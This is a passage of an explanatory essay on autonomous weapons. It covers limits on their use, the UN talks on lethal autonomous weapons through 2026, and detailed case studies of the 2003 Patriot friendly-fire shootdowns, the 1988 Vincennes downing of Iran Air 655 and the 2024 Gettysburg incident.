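A limit on time, area or the number of attacks caps the harm even if nobody knows what will go wrong. If the Army had required Patriot crews in 1991 to restart their computers every eight hours, Alpha Battery's range gate would have shifted by at most about 55 metres instead of 687, even if no one had known about the drifting clock.

Limits on area work the same way. Suppose a region has one object per 100 square kilometres that a drone would mistake for an enemy radar. A drone allowed to attack anywhere within 50 kilometres of a given point would have about 79 such objects in reach. Cutting the radius to 10 kilometres would leave about three, because area grows with the square of the radius.

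A time limit also makes a weapon's orders less likely to go out of date. A Harpy can stay in the air about 33 times as long as a HARM, so there is more time for a ceasefire to begin or a friendly unit to move into the area. A cap on the number of attacks limits the potential damage most directly. If each of the 50 flawed drones in the earlier example had to report back after its first attack, they could make at most 50 wrong attacks instead of 400, unless the people receiving the reports approved more.

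A weapon needs only a clock and its position to follow limits on time and area. These limits hold even if target recognition fails completely, though an enemy who sends false navigation signals might still lure a drone across its boundary. A limit on target types does depend on recognition, so a drone that may attack only radars will also attack whatever it mistakes for one. Such a limit still reduces harm if the permitted targets are rarely near civilians. Scharre thought in 2016 that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few such settings, for example undersea, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space.

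A single attack can cause a disaster. The patrol drone in the opening example hit a radar of the permitted type, and it could have done so inside its permitted area with its first shot. A commander worried about starting a war would have to forbid attacks altogether or require a person to approve each one.

### What limits cost

Limits on use reduce a weapon's effectiveness most where autonomy is most useful. A Harpy drone is valuable because it can wait over a wide area until a radar switches on. If the enemy learns that it must stop searching after 30 minutes, the radar crew can stay silent for 31. Covering the Harpy's full two and a half hours would then take five drones in succession. Similarly, a mobile missile launcher can escape by moving outside a fixed boundary, and a drone that needs permission to attack can't get it when the enemy jams its radio.

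A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles would lose much less from such limits. It needs only a short range, it works in seconds, and its crew can turn it off when no attack is likely. This makes a single limit for all autonomous weapons hard to justify. But estimates of how much limits would reduce military effectiveness are mostly guesswork. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the advantages and disadvantages of autonomous weapons were not yet clearly known, and an armed force that has measured them since then has good reason to keep the results secret.

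### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 the treaty's group of government experts concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

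By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had a more detailed draft, its *Rolling text* (2025). The terms were provisional, and many were worded only as what states "should" do. The draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. To meet that standard, states were to restrict the weapon's target types, duration of operation, area and number of attacks it could make on its own. They were also to prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning in real time, and to ensure that people could deactivate it promptly or that it would disable itself. The draft also called for realistic simulations before use. It gave no figures for these requirements, so a state could have accepted them in principle and still allowed a weapon to search for targets for a day.

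The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines how the report describes the weapons it covers. The description includes any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally attack a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The group's chair said the new phrase meant much the same, but Aurel Sari, who wrote the article, doubts this. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third system may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Under the new wording, people may not know in advance exactly which combination counts as an autonomous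 weapon.

Sari is mainly concerned with which equipment needs a legal review, but the point also applies to testing. Although testers can examine each sensor and missile separately, they cannot run 123,000 trials on a combination that is first assembled in combat.

According to a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair also said that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the "specific group of targets" themselves, and that naming a class of targets is not enough. This is close to the American definition, and the same problem arises if the tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

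Reaching consensus on the report required concessions. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how people control them. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that its references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress of the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

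Those negotiations have not begun. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed them for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for binding rules. When the conference ended on November 21, countries had agreed to talk for two more years and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but had not committed to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

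A binding treaty would also need a way to check that members obey it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements. For example, one Cold War treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. A limit on how long or where a drone can operate may be only a software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Physical limits, such as the size of a fuel tank or the number of missiles a drone can carry, would be easier to check.

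## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing the three men aboard. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. British and American investigators studied these cases, but the full American reports were classified, and the public accounts disagree about some of the main facts.

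A Patriot battery has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer finds and classifies targets, but an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there is much more to confuse with a missile. So when the Army first fielded it in 1984, it advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews began using that mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home, in Hawley's words, "very full of itself".

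In 2003 Patriot batteries were in Iraq and its neighbours to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

### The British Tornado

The first shootdown happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23 (still March 22 in London), according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Some later accounts give March 24.

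The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its IFF before the engines started, and on the way back the airmen noted that the switches were set correctly. The pilot began to descend at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight toward them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, and both airmen died instantly.

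The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers wrote very broad criteria to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

An encrypted IFF reply, known as Mode 4, would have prevented the mistake. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the Patriot crew had not loaded the codes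 for it. The board faulted the Patriot battery for this, though a power failure on the aircraft might have disabled both modes.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they could not see headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from the network. According to Scharre, the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and a person approved the shot.

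*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis supervised by Nancy Leveson, points out that all this left the battery with only one way to recognise a friendly aircraft. McCarthy writes that commanders knowingly accepted the missing data link because troops nearby needed protection. This is an inference, since the published summaries the thesis relies on do not describe such a decision, but somebody must have known that the equipment had not arrived.

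Sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, puts it at less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the board believed that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. The crew could have waited briefly if it had a minute, but hardly if it had less than ten seconds.

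The crew reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board, by contrast, listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement and an approach route that took no account of where the Patriots were.

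### The F-16 that fired on a battery

A day or two after the Tornado's loss (accounts differ), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile, which destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the Patriot running automatically while they took cover, and it had identified the F-16 as hostile.

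If that report is right, no one was supervising the battery when it misidentified the aircraft. It is unclear whether the battery would have fired. The pilot's response was reasonable given the information in the cockpit, and it shows how one side's faulty identification can lead someone whose own equipment is working properly to attack.

### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but the batteries could not fire until somebody brought the launchers to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a chance to look again before any shot.

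Just after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was near Karbala in central Iraq, flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile on their screens. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. White was killed. The precaution that commanders had adopted after the first shootdown contributed to the second.

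Hawley writes that the track the operators had seen was false, caused by interference with the radar, and that there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its own seeker as it gets close. According to Hawley, the seeker looked for the missile, found none, and steered toward White's F/A-18, which was nearby. Scharre treats this as a possibility and says that why the interceptor hit the jet is still unknown.

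Central Command concluded instead that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery made the error and notified the command center, which also marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also identified the jet as a missile and decided it was under attack. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", though both came from the same kind of radar and software. The center ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how the operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

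*Blue On Blue*, by the Texas television reporter Robert Riggs (2004), combines parts of both versions. Riggs had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and he relied on unnamed sources for what followed. They said the jet appeared as a highly credible missile, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's position. An officer then ordered the launchers up, which set off an automatic launch. The crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

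The public evidence mostly supports the second account. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also said that the aircraft itself was wrongly classified, as did Hawley in 2007. Riggs's sources said that the other F/A-18 changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile on another battery's screen, so the system was apparently labelling real aircraft as missiles. But it also displayed many missiles where nothing was flying. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, so a definite answer is unlikely.

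The accounts also disagree about what the order meant. In Hawley's account, the director meant it as an order to get ready, while in Central Command's, the center meant it as an order to fire. In a 2019 CNA report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Larry Lewis writes that the operator approved the Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". That is closer to Central Command's version and would make the weapon semi-autonomous in practice when it fired. In Hawley's version, it was a supervised autonomous weapon whose supervisor had lost track of its settings.

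About 100 miles to the south, a third battery, Alpha, nearly shot down the other F/A-18. Its officers had an order to launch, but they were farther from the apparent threat and had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, the screens of Echo Battery, which had fired on White, showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command center and had authority to shoot, but its crew no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the 15 tracks were friendly aircraft.

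If they were right, this was the closest the war came to a mass shootdown. Scharre argues that the Patriot's errors didn't multiply because people could stop the batteries once they saw something was wrong. Echo's restraint supports this argument, although the crew's distrust came from a death the day before.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's performance across the whole campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, since the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and none of the nine did any damage. (Iraq fired more than nine. Crews let another six go because of where they were going to land, as a Central Command spokesperson told Arms Control Today for *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.)

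The board found three main shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence units also shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust its software. The board said heavy missile attacks would require such a design. In Iraq, however, the nine engagements took place over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

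An invented error rate shows why those numbers matter. Suppose the system detects every hostile missile and raises one false alarm per 10,000 friendly sorties. Then 41,000 sorties produce about 4.1 false alarms, and

*share of alarms that are false = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hostile missiles)*

| Hostile missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1 | 31% |
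| 90 | 4.1 | 4.4% |
| 900 | 4.1 | 0.45% |

The machine is equally accurate in every row. With 900 missiles in the air, an operator who approves every alarm is right more than 99 percent of the time, and stopping to check each one could let real missiles through. With nine missiles, the same operator would fire at a friendly aircraft almost one time in three. A second check that threw out nine of every ten false alarms and kept all the true ones would cut the share of false alarms in the top row from 31 percent to about 4 percent, but a check by a crew who always agreed with the computer would leave it at 31 percent.

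American batteries actually shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 percent. That figure counts shots instead of alarms, and crews disregarded many false tracks without firing, so it does not directly test the example. The sample is also small. By the usual statistical standard, 2 out of 11 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The Patriot's record looks far better when measured against all sorties flown, at one shootdown for every 20,500. The Defense Science Board estimated that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

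The figures are worse for anti-radiation missiles alone, because the only engagement in that category was the mistaken one against the Tornado. Of the other ten engagements, nine were against ballistic missiles and one was against White's F/A-18. Broad criteria make sense where anti-radiation missiles are common, but they gave the crews in Kuwait very little protection in return for the added danger to aircraft.

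When a crew should fire remains an open question, because an incoming missile that the crew fails to stop can kill far more people than a mistaken shot, as happened at Dhahran in 1991. Lewis suggests that armed forces could accept more risk to an autonomous system to gain time to identify what is approaching. That risk is harder to accept for a Patriot battery, which has a crew, than for an uncrewed system.

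### Training and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, and the shootdowns did not surprise him. The team spent the summer and autumn reading the investigators' reports, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

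In Hawley's account, the engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without finding out whether people could do it. Operational tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified targets. The developers did not fully correct the problem, and training and procedures did not cover it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

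The Army had also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews after 1991. Instructors taught crews to operate the weapon much as they taught them to set it up, as a routine to master. The Army's own board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and said the Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training. Another Army briefing, obtained by Government Executive, found that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking other air traffic.

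Some warnings had come just before the war. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines, according to an internal Army report cited by Riggs. In Kuwait, Riggs watched false missiles appear on the screens of the battalion that later shot down White. A trainer from Raytheon, the manufacturer, could not reproduce them for practice. Once, a Raytheon employee burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterwards that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F/A-18.

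Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and he says an investigator later told him it had predicted everything that happened. That history gave him a reason to blame training and trust. But the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control and better training, and it finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane.

Poor training cannot be the whole explanation. The same Army trained the crews that shot down nine real missiles, and trusting the computer quickly helped them. It also trained the officers of Alpha Battery, who were right to disobey an order to launch, though they had more time than Echo's crew. Better training might teach crews which data to check first, but it cannot give them much more time to decide before a missile arrives.

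The investigators disagreed about how far to blame individuals. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for failing to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. In the end, Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Army changed

The quickest and bluntest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred their crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for crews to get permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, and the batteries did not fire again. The rule was in force for too short a time to judge its harms or benefits.

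Engineers later replaced the standby procedure with Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, so readying the system is no longer enough to make it fire, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that was better at classifying objects and matching tracks from different radars. The RAF's commander recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

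According to Brookings, a later Army manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either mode and typically choose automatic. This rule alone would have saved neither jet, because it protects an aircraft only if the system identifies it as one. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, and the target in the F/A-18 case was supposedly a ballistic missile, so the rule would have allowed automatic mode in both cases.

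Evidence about the effect of these changes comes mainly from tests. Hawley wrote that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in a trial of new software around 2006. The crews had not reached the performance their training was meant to produce, so it is hard to say how much the software contributed to these errors. After a later trial, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that operating the Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

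Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems in both the system and its training. A year later, Hawley was much less satisfied. He reported that instructors now covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but courses were not substantially longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became experts. Crews continued to make similar errors in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley's account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and he observed the tests himself.

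### Did the Patriot work as designed?

In the Tornado's case, the Patriot itself worked as designed. Its computer correctly applied broad criteria to an aircraft that met them and gave no IFF reply, and the crew followed their rules. But the assumptions about the surroundings were wrong: that friendly aircraft would identify themselves, that the battery would be connected to its headquarters, and that missiles would be common enough to justify shooting so quickly. The aircraft's IFF probably did malfunction, however, and the RAF board believed that a working one would have prevented the shot, so the accident depended on a broken part as well as a bad specification.

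The F/A-18 shootdown was only partly a case of a weapon working as designed. If Hawley's account of the order is right, the launch went as designed, because a battery in automatic mode is supposed to fire when its launchers are ready and it has a ballistic missile to shoot at. But a missile-defence radar that reports a missile where there is only interference, or a jet, has failed at its main task, whether or not its software met every written requirement. Too little is publicly known about the F-16 incident to say whether the battery failed to meet its specification or met a poor one.

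## Warship shootdowns: USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to the Patriot, combines radar, computers and missiles to protect ships from air attack. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes used it to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Both times the captain decided to fire, so Aegis was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, and the safeguard of human approval failed to prevent a wrong attack.

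### What Aegis automates

The radar detects aircraft at long range and tracks many at once. Computers work out each one's position, course, speed and altitude, query its IFF transponder, and send the results to other ships and to consoles in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights. People decide what each aircraft is. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Rear Admiral Fogarty, 1988) records that the Vincennes's crew had set up the system that day with an automatic rule that would have labelled an aircraft "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. No airliner in the Gulf came close to that height and speed, so the crew had to label airliners themselves.

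Only the captain and the tactical action officer, one of the captain's senior deputies in the center, could authorise a missile. Several people then had to enter their parts of the order, and Aegis rejected incomplete orders. In the last two minutes before the shot, one operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to guide the missile, without success, because the officer who had to authorise it kept skipping the step of choosing a weapon. This safeguard ensured that the order was complete but did not check whether the target was the right one.

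### The seven minutes of Flight 655

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly hit an American frigate, the USS Stark. The Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and American commanders warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

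On the morning of July 3, Iranian gunboats fired toward a helicopter from the Vincennes. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, after them and opened fire at 9:43. Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. Fogarty's team reconstructed the rest from the ship's data tapes (times are the ship's, distances are in nautical miles):

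| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every track from Iran |
| 9:49 | 40 | 4,000 | First radio warning |
| 9:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Another operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 9:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Rogers tells his superior in Bahrain that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
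| 9:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 9:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Late in this minute, Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 9:54:05 | 12 | 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 9:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 9:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | It hits |

The airliner climbed the whole way inside a civilian corridor 20 miles wide and was flying at about 380 knots by the end. Its pilot probably never heard the warnings, which went out on distress frequencies during a busy climb and did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for.

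Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and for most of that time he was watching the gunboats. The first gun had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring a second one to bear, and the turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center.

### How accurate data became a false report

Military aircraft can answer IFF queries with codes that airliners do not have. Flight 655 sent only its civilian code, but an operator's separate IFF display showed a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The display picked up replies from only one area at a time. The operator pointed it at the airfield as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric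 conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The main Aegis computer never linked a military code to Flight 655.

After someone called out that the aircraft was an F-14, that label went up on the large screen and almost nobody questioned it. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, a sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the airport was in another time zone and the airliner was late.

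The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain. They came mainly from the sailor who relayed information on air tracks, and his console showed that it was climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same figures on his own console but passed the reports on without looking at them. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

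Navy doctors thought that stress had led the sailor to fit what he saw to the attack he expected. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have swapped altitude and distance, or called out only distances, which others took for altitudes. Several crew members remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched one of these memories to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit.

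Cox gives a different explanation, based on track numbers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, had numbered the same aircraft 4131, and Aegis correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 then went to a military jet over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and received accurate information about the military jet, which was descending at 450 knots, instead of the airliner.

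Fogarty ruled out that two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the data link, but somebody could still have asked about the old number, 4474. The tapes show that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds at 9:52, when the jet that now had that number was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 to 450 knots. However, 4474 left the system about 40 seconds later, before the wrong altitudes began to reach Rogers, so the reused number explains the speed they remembered better than it explains the reported descent.

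### A system designed for the open ocean

Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that this disappointed many critics of the Navy's shipbuilding, and put the system's cost at $570 million. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed Fogarty's report and agreed with the finding. He added that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

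The finding is right in the narrow sense that the radar, the computers and the data link all met their specifications. But Fogarty also wrote that the Navy had designed its methods of telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for use in the open ocean. Civilian air routes covered at least half of the Gulf, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed it each week. A long-range radar normally gives a crew time to think, but Flight 655 was only 47 miles away when it left the runway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* contrasted the half-peace in the Gulf with the all-out conflict the Navy had built the radar for.

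The displays were poorly suited to this setting. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so he relied on crew members to read it from smaller consoles and call it out. The separate IFF display followed an aircraft only if the operator adjusted it by hand. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider changing both. This was the kind of accident Leveson describes, in which the parts of a system work badly together, and here those parts included the crew.

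The Navy's reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably had not been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, accurate reports might not have saved the airliner, because the crew was already under orders to assume that an aircraft from Iran was an enemy until something showed otherwise.

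### What the investigation left out

David Carlson, captain of the USS Sides, also received the Vincennes's identification of the aircraft as an F-14 and got no answer from it by radio, but he judged that it was no threat. It was slow and climbing, it showed no radar emissions, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Fogarty recorded this judgment but did not examine what it implied about Rogers's decision. Carlson criticised the omission in an article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in August 1993.

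Carlson recalled that when he heard Rogers meant to shoot, he wondered whether he had misread the situation. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, and Carlson thought, "He must know something I don't know." He kept his assessment to himself. His own crew recognised the civilian IFF code almost as the Vincennes fired its missiles. The admiral in Bahrain had no usable live data link and could not check the report of an F-14. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the admiral's reasons for agreeing to the shot. The reputation of Aegis thus weakened two outside checks on a decision that the system's data did not support.

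(Officials also told reporters that the Elmer Montgomery had seen the airliner level or climbing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. Fogarty found that the Montgomery never had it on radar, so the Sides is the better witness.)

The U.S. Naval Institute article also criticizes how the Vincennes came to be in a gunfight. The public version of the report omitted that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters at about 9:40. Rogers received permission to fire on the gunboats at 9:41, a minute before they turned toward his ship. That detail became public only when Crowe testified to Congress in 1992. A month before the shootdown, Rogers had also followed an Iranian frigate so closely that headquarters told him to back off. In his book, Rogers describes that incident as an example of his caution.

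These facts undercut the investigation's main excuse, which was the lack of time between 9:47 and 9:54. The gunfight was partly the result of Rogers's decision to chase the boats, but Fogarty treated it as a condition Rogers had to cope with. If Rogers had stayed farther south, he would have had more time and fewer distractions.

Nobody was punished for the Vincennes shootdown. Crist had censured one officer, but the defense secretary ordered the censure withdrawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* reported that the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee planned a separate inquiry.

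### The Gettysburg and the two jets marked "unknown"

By December 2024 the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in a little over a year. The Gettysburg commanded air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. On the night of December 21, the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation report a year later, and most of what follows comes from journalists who read it.

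The cruiser had two systems for identifying friendly aircraft, and neither was reliable. Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been getting worse for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system sometimes showed old data or failed to match a reply to the right track. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on duty did not know the IFF was failing. They had just taken over from the previous watch, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser also had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before it fired, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

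The crew had other ways to know what was in the air, but little practice using them with the carrier. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An earlier ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of a refuelling ship. Nobody from the cruiser helped to plan the strike, and some of its watch team did not understand when the jets would return. Commanders then reassigned several of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges.

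As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s were still approaching the carrier. The cruiser's crew tagged them "unknown" instead of "friendly" and mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time the Gettysburg fired at the first jet. The jet's two crew members thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at the second jet, which had just taken on fuel from the first. The pilot switched on the afterburners and saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

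By then someone had said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that the targets might be friendly, and a lawyer on the strike group's staff had already noticed the markings of friendly aircraft on a supposed enemy missile. Yet the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ adds that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so some warnings evidently came from people who lacked the authority or a clear channel to stop the shooting.

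### Faulty equipment and a wrong decision

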